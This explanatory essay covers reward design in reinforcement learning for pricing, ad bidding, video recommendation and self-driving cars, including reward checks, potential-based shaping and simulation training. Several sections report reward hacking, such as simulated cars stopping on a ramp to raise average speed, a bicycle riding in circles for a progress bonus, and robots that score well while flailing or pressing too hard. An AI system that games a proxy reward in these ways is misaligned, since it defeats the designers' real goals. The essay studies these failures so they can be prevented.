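Suppose a product sells for 100 yuan on Monday, when 1,000 people visit and 2% buy, and for 110 yuan on Tuesday, when a promotion brings 3,000 visitors and 1.5% buy. Revenue rises from 2,000 to 4,950 yuan, so the higher price looks much better. But revenue per visitor falls from 2.00 to 1.65 yuan, which makes the lower price look better. *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found that revenue per visitor had a clearer relationship with price than revenue did, and used it as the reward.

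Rewarding revenue per visitor worked for luxury goods but not for fast-moving goods such as groceries. Over 90 days, the correlation between price and revenue per visitor was −0.57 for luxury goods, meaning that lower prices went with higher revenue per visitor. For fast-moving goods it was only 0.15, because revenue per visitor rose and fell for other reasons. The researchers therefore rewarded the change in revenue per visitor since an earlier day. In an offline test on more than 40,000 fast-moving products, rewarding the change from one day to the next gave better and steadier results.

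It may seem that rewarding changes would alter the goal, but over a long period it does not. Let xₜ be revenue per visitor on day t and γ the discount factor. If pricing continues indefinitely, the discounted sum of the daily changes is

Σ γᵗ⁻¹(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹xₜ − x₀,

where both sums start at day 1. Since x₀ is fixed before the system sets its first price, the new reward ranks policies exactly as the old one does. The benefit must come from easier learning, probably because the network no longer has to account for each product's usual level of revenue. In a short sale the equivalence breaks down. Without discounting, the changes add up to the last day's level minus the first, so the days between would not count at all.

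Liu and colleagues could not measure the effect by splitting customers into two groups because, they say, it is illegal to show different customers different prices at the same time. They instead compared groups of products matched by brand, category and sales behaviour. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how much each group changed from the same period a year earlier. Before the test, two matched groups under the same pricing policy had almost equal year-on-year changes in revenue per visitor, at 1.00 and 0.99 on a rescaled measure.

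For 30 days, the system then priced 1,000 fast-moving products while managers priced 3,000 similar ones. The average year-on-year gain was 5.10 times as large for the system's products as for the managers'. This compares gains, not total revenue, and without the size of the managers' gain we can't tell how much money it represents. The managers were also a fairly weak baseline, since they usually set prices at the start of the month and changed them only for products with disappointing revenue.

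In a separate test, the system priced 500 luxury products during a 15-day sale, with profit per visitor as the reward. On a rescaled measure, the system averaged 0.16 and managers pricing similar products averaged −0.04. The managers had increased revenue by selling below cost, which a reward based on revenue would also have encouraged. The system also sold below cost on one day, but profits rose afterwards and its total remained positive.

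Matching can miss differences between products, so random assignment is safer. *Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (2019) describes a trial at Alibaba that randomly assigned 40 of 390 slow-selling products to another pricing algorithm. Average revenue per customer rose more in that group than in the control group on 26 of 30 days.

### Agents that bid against each other

The systems described so far each had their own reward and little effect on one another, but in an advertising auction one advertiser's gain can be another's loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that gives each advert on Alibaba's shopping search its own learning agent. Every hour the agent chooses a multiplier α, and the system bids α times the predicted probability that the shopper will buy. The reward is the value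 of purchases in that hour, and the agent must make the advert's budget last the day.

The schedule is hourly because individual auctions vary too much from day to day, whereas the hourly pattern of clicks and purchases is fairly stable. An agent that learned from individual auctions improved purchases per yuan spent by 250% on the day it trained on, but did 10% worse than the existing method on another day. The hourly agent improved purchases per yuan by 120% and 99% respectively.

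These figures come from a simulator, which replays logged auctions with different bids. Zhao and colleagues used it for exploration because they could not afford many random bids on the live platform. In a live test on ten adverts with no keywords in common, the average gain was 35%, about a third of the simulated gain. Results for individual adverts ranged from a loss of 10% to a gain of 65%.

When the researchers ran agents for 1,000 adverts together, the average gain was only 6%. Competition is a likely reason. Suppose one agent raises its bid and wins a shopper who spends 100 yuan but would otherwise have spent 80 with another advertiser. The agent's reward rises by 100 yuan, but total purchases rise by only 20. If the other agent responds with a higher bid, both may pay more for about the same sales.

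The solution was to give each agent two rewards, one based on its own results and one based on the results of all the agents. This weakens the incentive to take a sale from another advert when doing so barely changes the total. The gain rose from 6% to 13%.

The comparison between 6% and 13% is more informative than the one between 35% and 6%, because the ten adverts were specially selected and may have differed in other ways. Zhao and colleagues ran the larger test on a single day, so it is weak evidence about lasting effects. With a shared reward, a particular advertiser may also lose sales that an agent rewarded more for that advertiser's own results would have won, even if the average result improves.

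### Watch time and satisfaction

In inventory and bidding, a company can measure what it wants. A video platform can count clicks and minutes watched, but these are imperfect proxies for what viewers value, because people sometimes watch things they later regret. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, the 2019 work on a YouTube recommender, illustrates the usual choice of maximising engagement, in this case the total expected over several days. Planning further ahead does not fix the proxy, since a system can get better at increasing watch time without recommending videos that people are glad they watched.

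YouTube told Fortune (2019) that it had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The company's current description of its recommendations also mentions satisfaction surveys. YouTube does not say in either statement how much weight it gives surveys relative to watch time.

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes one way Google researchers have put survey answers into a reinforcement learning reward. Only a tiny fraction of viewing comes with a survey answer, so the researchers train one network to predict satisfaction for everything a user watches. They train a second network to choose recommendations, with the predicted satisfaction as part of its reward. They report promising offline and live experiments on a large commercial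 platform, but they do not name it, so this is not direct evidence about YouTube's production system.

Predicted satisfaction still needs a weight. Suppose one video has 10 minutes of watch time and a predicted satisfaction of 0.3, and another has 6 minutes and 0.9. If the reward is watch time plus weighted satisfaction, the second video gets the higher reward only if a full point of satisfaction is worth more than about 7 minutes. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) sets the weights for viewing time, likes, shares and comments by analysing how each relates to the time users later spend in the app. This bases the weights on data, but it defines satisfaction as future engagement.

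*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou that learns more directly from survey answers. Kuaishou asks some viewers whether they are satisfied with the video they are watching. The survey appears on about 0.5% of views, and viewers answer fewer than 2% of those surveys, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, the much larger amount of data about clicks and watch time would outweigh these answers.

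The system has a small, separate set of parameters that only survey answers can change. It uses a version of direct preference optimisation, a method from language model training, to push the main ranking towards videos that viewers called satisfying and away from those they did not. It learns from pairs of videos and never calculates an explicit reward, so this is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

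Kuaishou tested the system for seven days on 5.1% of its main traffic, in two parts of its service.

| Change relative to the existing system | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

Watch time and surveyed satisfaction improved together, so a platform may not have to sacrifice one for the other, at least at first. The test doesn't show what happens when they conflict, and a week is too short to tell whether people come to regret their viewing. The survey is also a proxy, since it records the immediate reactions of the few people who choose to answer, and Kuaishou used the same question to train the system and to judge it.

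## Writing and checking a reward for driving

A car has to reach its destination without hitting anything, obey traffic law, keep its passengers comfortable, and avoid endangering or delaying other people on the road. These goals are measured in different units and often conflict. For example, a car can avoid driving into anything by staying parked, but then it never reaches its destination.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which penalizes scraping a bollard as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some researchers make the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed. Others also penalize a short time to collision, so the learner receives a penalty before it crashes.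 Progress terms usually reward speed or distance, although a car can earn these rewards while driving away from its destination. Comfort terms penalize hard acceleration or sharp steering, but nine of the publications in the review have no comfort term.

### A published reward, term by term

CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving that many researchers use. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write out the reward that its developers published in 2017:

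r = Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

Each Δ is a change since the last step. The variable d is the distance covered along the shortest route, in metres, and v is the speed, in kilometres per hour. Collision damage, c, runs from 0 to 1. The variable s is the share of the car on the pavement, and o is the share in the other lane. An episode ends when the car arrives, collides or runs out of time.

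Knox and colleagues estimate the undiscounted return for three versions of a one-kilometre trip. A car that accelerates to 60 km/h and arrives gets 1,000 + 3 = 1,003 points. One that swerves into the other lane and crashes halfway gets 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501. One that stays parked gets 0.

The damage term is so small that wrecking the car reduces the reward only as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. The reward still discourages crashing, because a collision ends the episode and the learner loses the other 500 points. But if the learner can't drive safely, the reward gives it no incentive to stay parked.

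The progress term has a less obvious fault. A car that stops halfway on every trip makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest, but most passengers would rather have a ride cancelled than be left halfway to their destination.

### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, writing to the researchers for missing information. They propose eight checks for a reward. Failing any of the first four in the table means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

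| Check | What it detects | Result for published driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Order of preference | A higher return for a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving "pays" at a crash rate people would not accept | All 9 rewards |
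| Loopholes | A bad habit that the reward encourages | No catastrophic case, but one racing car kept to the centre of the track |
| Missing outcomes | Indifference to something that matters, such as comfort | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two charges for one harm, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward tuned until one algorithm did well | All 8 teams that described their process |
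| Incomplete description | No clear statement of the reward, discount factor, time step or ending | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping check applies to terms such as a penalty for changing lanes, which usually encourages steady driving but also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten papers in the detailed group had such terms, and none separated them from the real goal. Most also judged the trained car by measures other than its return, which makes it hard to tell whether bad driving came from poor training or from a bad reward.

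Engineers can test for a loophole much as they test the order of preference. They calculate the return of a drive that contains the bad habit, then edit out the habit and calculate the return again. If the original drive has the higher return, more training probably won't remove the habit.

These results cover research papers published by about 2020, mostly on simulated cars, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. They don't show which rewards companies with cars on the road were using. Still, most of the nine rewards failed the check on the order of preference, which takes only a few minutes of arithmetic.

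### How many kilometres per crash?

The risk check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same reward. Suppose the reward is 1 point per kilometre and −100 per crash. A car that crashes once every D kilometres earns on average 1 − 100/D points per kilometre. At D = 100 this is zero, the same as staying parked. At D = 200 the car earns half a point per kilometre, so the learner does better by driving.

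For rewards with more terms, Knox and colleagues compare the returns G of a crash, an idle car and a successful trip. They solve for p, the share of trips that must succeed for driving to break even:

G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

One published reward for crossing an intersection gives −0.01 every fifth of a second, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Crossing in four seconds returns 0.8, crashing halfway returns −10.1, and waiting for the full 20 seconds returns −1. Trying to cross and waiting have the same expected return when the probability of crossing safely is p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is about one crash every 110 metres.

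Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashes about once per kilometre scores the same as one that doesn't drive. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 drives about 2,000 times as far between crashes.

Crash statistics show how large the penalty would have to be to match an average driver. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, reports 39,254 deaths, or 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles, which implies about 3.30 trillion miles (5.31 trillion kilometres) of driving. The number of vehicles involved in crashes comes from a National Safety Council (NSC) summary that lists NHTSA's estimates beside the council's own.

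| Crashes counted | Vehicles involved in 2024 | Kilometres per vehicle involved |
|---|---|---|
| All, including unreported (NSC estimate) | 23.3 million | 228,000 |
| All police-reported | 10.9 million | 485,000 |
| Police-reported, with injuries | 3.07 million | 1.7 million |
| Fatal | 55,620 | 95 million |

With a reward of 1 point per kilometre, the break-even penalty for a crash equals the average number of kilometres per crash. If the designer wants driving to have a positive expected reward only when the car has fewer police-reported crashes per kilometre than the average human-driven car, the penalty must be about 485,000 points, not 100. A penalty of about 970,000 would require half the human crash rate. The national average mixes motorways with city streets, so a taxi service in a city centre would need its own figure.

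The size of the penalty also affects a car that already drives well. With a penalty of 100, a car that averages 50 km/h and crashes every 485,000 km earns just under 50 points an hour. One that averages 60 km/h and crashes every 1,000 km earns 54. The learner therefore gains by driving 20% faster, even if it crashes 485 times as often per kilometre.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which would avoid arbitrary weights. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. But a positive total would only mean that driving is better than parking, and the public would probably compare the car with a human driver. If each kilometre of travel is worth a dollar and deaths are the only cost, driving breaks even at one death per 11.6 million km. The American average in 2024 was one per 135 million km, so the reward would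 favour driving over parking even at nearly 12 times the human death rate.

A practical objection to large collision penalties is that a car crashes constantly when it starts learning, so it may correctly learn to stay parked and then never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this is a problem but reject a permanently low penalty as the solution. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

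### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

The other common solution is to add rewards for intermediate progress. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of added reward never changes which policy is best. Klassen (2016) sets out the proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

The designer first gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that is higher in more promising states. In driving, this could be the distance covered so far. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

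F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between cancel, however many steps there are. If every ending has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The learner can't change where it started, so the extra reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their order. Similarly, the value of every action in any state s falls by Φ(s), so the best action there doesn't change.

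A plain bonus for progress doesn't cancel in this way. In Klassen's example, a bicycle moves through a row of four positions. It loses 1 point for each move between positions and gains 100 for leaving the last position for the goal, so the direct route scores −3 + 100 = 97. Moving forward one position and back again loses 2 points. If the designer adds 3 points for every forward move, the same round trip gains 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle can score more by repeating it than by finishing. With a potential that rises by 3 at each position, moving back loses an extra 3 points, so the round trip again loses 2.

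Klassen quotes a 1998 study in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

CARLA's progress term avoids that problem, because a car that turns back loses the points it gained. But it fails the test when a car crashes, because the car keeps the points it has gained so far. Suppose the real goal is worth 1,000 points on arrival, the potential is the number of metres covered, and there is no discounting. Under a reward that passes the test, a car that crashes at 500 metres has collected 500 points of extra reward, but it loses all 500 on the last step because the potential drops to zero when the episode ends. It is left with only the collision penalty, so it scores below a parked car however small the penalty is.

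Discounting can also break the guarantee. If γ is 0.99 and the reward is simply the change in distance, the learner favours the route with the faster start, even if both routes take the same time.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. The learner would then need to look only one step ahead, because the best action would have an average shaped reward of zero and any worse action would have a negative one. Nobody knows those values before training, so designers use estimates such as the remaining distance. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit depends on the learner's initial value estimates and on the task's own rewards, and that shifting the whole potential up or down can make learning more efficient. The theorem also applies whether or not the original reward is correct. Shaping would preserve the best policy for a reward with a collision penalty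 of 100 just as it would for one with a penalty of 485,000.

### Stronger learners and flawed proxies

A reward can contain a serious fault that nobody notices because the learner isn't good enough to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated settings: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained policies on them, and measured how well the policies did on the true reward.

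In one traffic task, the learner controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The goal is a short average commute, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the highway traffic, while larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges at 20 metres per second and slows the others from 30 to 28, the average speed is 27.6. If it stops on the ramp, the others stay at 30 and the average is 28.5. Stopping therefore scores better on the proxy, average speed, even though the passengers in the stopped car never get to work.

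The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as the networks grew. In four of these, it fell suddenly because the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour at a certain size. Pan and colleagues found similar effects in single tasks when they trained for longer or let the learner control acceleration more finely. Testing a reward on a small network may therefore not reveal how a larger one will behave.

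Checking that the proxy and the true reward are correlated is not enough either. They were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including some in which the policy exploited the proxy. The correlation was somewhat lower after training than at the start, but still high. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector had a below 60% chance of ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one on at least one task, compared with 50% for guessing.

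The share of five in nine is weak evidence of how often real rewards fail, since the researchers chose the flaws. Some of their "true" rewards are also debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than smaller ones. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented, but many patients would prefer the safer treatment. The merging task is better evidence, because hardly anyone would defend the result.

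### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably. The danger is that the final reward suits only the algorithm they used. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small simulated task in which an animal lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The animal can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

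A reward for this task needs only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained learners on 5,196 such rewards, ranked the rewards by the true score, then changed one training setting and ranked them again. The rank correlation would have been close to 1 if the same rewards had done well each time. It was between 0.04 and 0.12 across different discount factors and learning rates, and between −0.08 and 0.25 across four algorithms, which were compared on a smaller set of 107 rewards.

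One reward gave 0.1 when the animal was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 training episodes, the animal averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99. Someone who tuned the reward at 0.8 and then raised the discount factor to extend the planning horizon might have blamed the algorithm for the drop.

The researchers also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm. Sixteen submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. A common mistake was to score how good each situation seemed without considering how the scores would add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both.

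If the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under this reward is never to eat, even though the ranking looks sensible. Even if the animal stays free of thirst on the way to the food, it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the walk, about 10 while it eats for ten steps, and −9 on the thirsty walk back. The total is 3.7 points over 28 steps, compared with 8.4 for standing at the water and drinking the whole time.

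Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their reward, meaning that they had tried another reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is weaker evidence than the computational results, because the threshold for "clearly better" was only four steps per 200-step episode, and some difference of that size is likely when comparing several rewards across three algorithms. The computational results come from one toy task, but they still give a driving team good reason to repeat its checks on the reward whenever it changes the algorithm or discount factor.

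### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. Eureka, the best-known system, gives a model a description of the task and usually the simulator's source code. The model writes several reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy on each and keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task. It then shows the model that score and how each term of the reward changed during training, and the model revises the reward.

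*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, shows one such round for a simulated robot arm pressing a button. The model wrote eight rewards, and a policy trained on each for a million steps. All eight reward programs ran correctly, but the policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. According to the study, rewards from systems of this kind typically far surpass those that people write.

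Later systems mostly change how the search chooses between rewards. REvolve keeps a population of candidates instead of only the best one. RDA uses ratings of pictures of the robot at work, produced by a model that can interpret images, and never uses the benchmark's score. The October study ran six published methods with equal amounts of training on four sets of simulated robot tasks. REvolve did best on three sets and RDA on the fourth, but the other methods' results were hard to tell apart.

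The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- saving the policy from the point in training where it earned the most reward
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- judging candidates by success at the task
- showing the model its last four attempts

Combining a few simple choices produced two methods that came first and second overall. The first ranks candidates by the reward supplied with each benchmark, and the second relies on image ratings.

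High scores did not always mean good behaviour. On a set of tasks for humanoid robots, 9 of 67 policies earned more than three-quarters of the benchmark's own reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural because the robots flailed instead of walking or crawling. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand, one that made the robot hop facing backwards and one that made it rock in place, and these scored about as well. The benchmark's reward was therefore at fault, not only the search. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

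Only two people, both co-authors of the study, rated the behaviour, but a robot hopping backwards is easy to judge. The ratings also show where automatic judges are likely to fail. Human ratings of success agreed well with the benchmark for the robot arm (correlation 0.78) but only weakly for the care tasks (0.36). Force is hard to see in a video, so a model that rates pictures also needs the force readings.

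This kind of search is especially difficult in driving because crashes are rare. A test of a million steps, as long as one of the button-pressing runs, would cover about 1,400 km at ten steps a second and 50 km/h. A car that crashed 100 times as often as the average human-driven car would still finish about three in four such tests without a crash, so the search could easily select that car's reward as the best.

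## Gathering driving experience on roads and in simulation

Even a reward that passes every sanity check is useless until the learner has experience to apply it to, including mistakes. Collecting those mistakes by trial and error on public roads is too dangerous. One recent training run in simulation covered 1.6 billion km. At the average American crash rate, a real fleet would have about 3,300 police-reported crashes over that distance, including about 17 fatal ones, and a learner starts out far worse than the average driver.

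A car that always drives carefully seldom gets into situations it has to recover from, so its logs contain little about how to recover. Developers therefore stop the car's mistakes early, train it on recordings of human driving, or let it make mistakes in a simulator.

### A safety driver who supplies the reward

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) at the British company Wayve trained a two-seat electric car on a real road to follow a lane using a single camera, with a safety driver ready to take over. At each step the network chooses a steering angle and a target speed. The reward is the car's forward speed, and the episode ends when the safety driver intervenes, so the undiscounted return is the distance covered without help. The method doesn't require mapping the road or measuring the car's position in the lane.

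The car explored through noise added to the network's output. Each noise value depends on the one before:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + θ(μ − xₜ) + σεₜ

Here εₜ is a new random draw at each step, σ sets its size, μ is the level to which the noise returns, and θ is how fast it returns. The best settings in Wayve's simulator were 0.6 for θ and 0.4 for σ. With these settings and μ at 0, a push of 0.5 to the left shrinks to 0.2 at the next step, before the new draw is added. Successive errors therefore tend to go in the same direction, which moves the car across the lane instead of only shaking the wheel. Larger noise exposes the learner to more situations, but smaller noise that dies away quickly is easier for the safety driver to anticipate, so the team had to balance the two.

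| Policy | Training on the road | Distance per intervention in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 7 m |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 23 m |
| Learned from raw images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 143 m |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | No intervention in 250 m |

Kendall and colleagues' best version had driven less than 200 metres in training, which is very little, but the setting was very narrow. They trained and tested the car on the same 250-metre stretch of private road, and an episode ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h. They had also tuned the algorithm in simulation beforehand, and they report only the best result for each version.

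The safety driver could also undo an episode that ended for a reason unrelated to the car's driving, such as someone else wanting to use the road. Otherwise, the learner would have treated the interruption as a failure.

The reward would be harder to use in ordinary traffic. It doesn't depend on reaching a destination, so a car could increase its return by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain. It also becomes less informative as the car improves, because the car has fewer failures to learn from. The best version averaged 18 metres per training episode, so it failed every few seconds of driving. A car that needed help once every 1,000 km would fail once every 20 hours at 50 km/h.

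### Adding a safety reward to human driving

Training on recordings of human drivers avoids most of the danger of gathering experience on roads. In imitation learning, a network learns to choose the actions that people chose in the same situations. The network does well in common situations, but the recordings contain few examples of dangerous ones, and the training does not treat hitting a pedestrian as worse than taking a bend slightly wide.

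Researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, and their collaborators added a reward to fill this gap. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy π on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ E[ log π(a | s) ].

The first term is the discounted return when the policy drives in a simulator. The second is calculated on the recordings and is higher when the policy gives more probability to the action that the human driver took. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts. Both terms guide the policy in familiar situations, but in situations unlike any recording it relies mainly on the reward. In practice, the researchers alternated between the two terms, making eight reinforcement learning updates for every imitation update.

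The reward has two parts. The collision part is zero if the nearest vehicle is at least a metre away, and falls by 1 point for each metre closer, so a gap of 0.4 metres gives −0.6. The off-road part is zero if the car is at least a metre inside the edge of the road, and falls to −2 if it is a metre outside. These penalties start before the car collides or leaves the road, and they led to fewer failures than a simple penalty for either event. They don't have the form that the shaping theorem requires, so they could make the car avoid a narrow gap that a person would safely drive through.

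A car parked in the middle of its lane gets the highest possible reward, zero, as long as nobody comes near it, so it is the imitation term that makes the car drive. The algorithm, soft actor-critic, encourages exploration by adding a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. All the resulting mistakes happen in the simulator.

The researchers used a separate model to rank scenes by the risk of a collision or near miss. The table shows results for policies trained on the riskiest 10% of scenes. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road within a scene of about ten seconds. Progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

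| Method | Failures, riskiest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Combined method | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combined method had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method on the riskiest scenes. Over all scenes it had slightly more failures, although the difference is within the variation between training runs. It also covered less distance, which gave it fewer chances to hit something. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without greatly increasing failures, while a large one made the car less safe.

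These figures are harder to interpret because the simulator's other road users repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the car. If the car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the vehicle behind may hit it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. The researchers examined 40 failures of each of the two stronger methods. In 15 of the combined method's failures and 6 of the imitation method's, another road user hit the car because the car had departed from the recording, so the combined method may be safer than its score suggests. However, 7 of its failures involved moving into another lane, compared with none for imitation, and the reward had no term for traffic rules.

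### Crowds of simulated drivers

Simulated traffic that reacts avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide how it behaves. In self-play, copies of the learner drive all the vehicles. *TerraZero* (2026), which also describes a self-play system, notes that training gets harder automatically as the surrounding traffic improves along with the learner.

Apple's GIGAFLOW, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), is the best-known example of gathering driving experience in simulation. It used no human driving data. It simulated 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, all controlled by one network. A full run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated cost of under $5 per million km, a full run costs less than $8,000.

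Each agent is rewarded for reaching its goals and penalized for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing stop lines on red. The reward also includes smaller terms, such as those for lane position and reversing. At the start of an episode, the simulator randomly draws many of the weights on these terms for each agent. The network receives the weights of the agent it is controlling, but not those of the other agents.

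For example, suppose pulling into a small gap saves time worth 1 point but has a 2% chance of a crash. An agent that loses 100 points for a crash expects to lose 1 point by going, so it waits, while an agent that loses 10 points expects to gain 0.8, so it goes. The same network therefore drives one car cautiously and another aggressively, and it has to learn to cope when another car cuts in front of the cautious one.

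GIGAFLOW also makes as many as 5% of agents occasionally blind to other vehicles, and as many as 10% brake sharply for no reason. If 5% of agents are inattentive, the chance that at least one of the 20 nearest to a given car is inattentive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Cars therefore often meet rare kinds of driver, in combinations that nobody had to script. Training excludes the impaired agents' own experience, so the network doesn't learn to drive like them.

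As the policy improves, uneventful driving comes to make up most of the data. The system therefore discards about 80% of its experience, keeping the steps where an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. This more than doubled training speed. Some skills still took a lot of practice. In one test, several lanes of cars had to merge into one around an obstruction. The cars succeeded only sometimes after about 3 million km of training, but reliably after about 90 million.

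GIGAFLOW limits red lights to ten seconds in training to compensate for a weakness in the reward. Discounting reduces the value of rewards that come after a long wait, so a car may get a higher return by running a red light. Suppose that the goal beyond the light is worth 10 points, running the light carries a 5-point penalty, and each step of 0.3 seconds has a discount factor of 0.99. Running the light returns 5. Waiting ten seconds returns about 7.2, but waiting a minute returns only 1.3. With the ten-second limit, agents with a high penalty for running red lights never learn that doing so can increase their return. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the trained cars also waited at the longer lights in the tests. This result is useful, but it depends on the policy not having learned that the reward would favour running a longer light.

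The policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, two of which use scenes recorded from real traffic. On the largest benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenes. The researchers judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed most of the others to simulated cars that swerved into it or to scenes that began with a collision under way.

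GIGAFLOW averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. The paper compares this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, but the two figures measure different things. In the simulated test, the same policy controlled every road user, with settings that put safety first and less random disturbance than in training. The result shows that the cars drive well around each other, but it is much weaker evidence of how one of them would drive among people.

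### Between simulated traffic and real roads

Cars that train only with each other can settle on habits that people don't share. If every simulated driver gives way to the car on the narrower road, traffic flows well and everyone earns a high reward, but the first human driver who doesn't give way may cause a crash. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It addresses the problem by adding a reward for driving that is likely under a model of human behaviour.

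Self-play may need only a little human data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares self-play with and without recordings of human driving, testing both in traffic made up of cars that follow simple rules. With 100 training maps, 30 minutes of recordings reduced the rate of at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8%, while three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Increasing the number of maps to 10,000 had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 3.2% without any human data.

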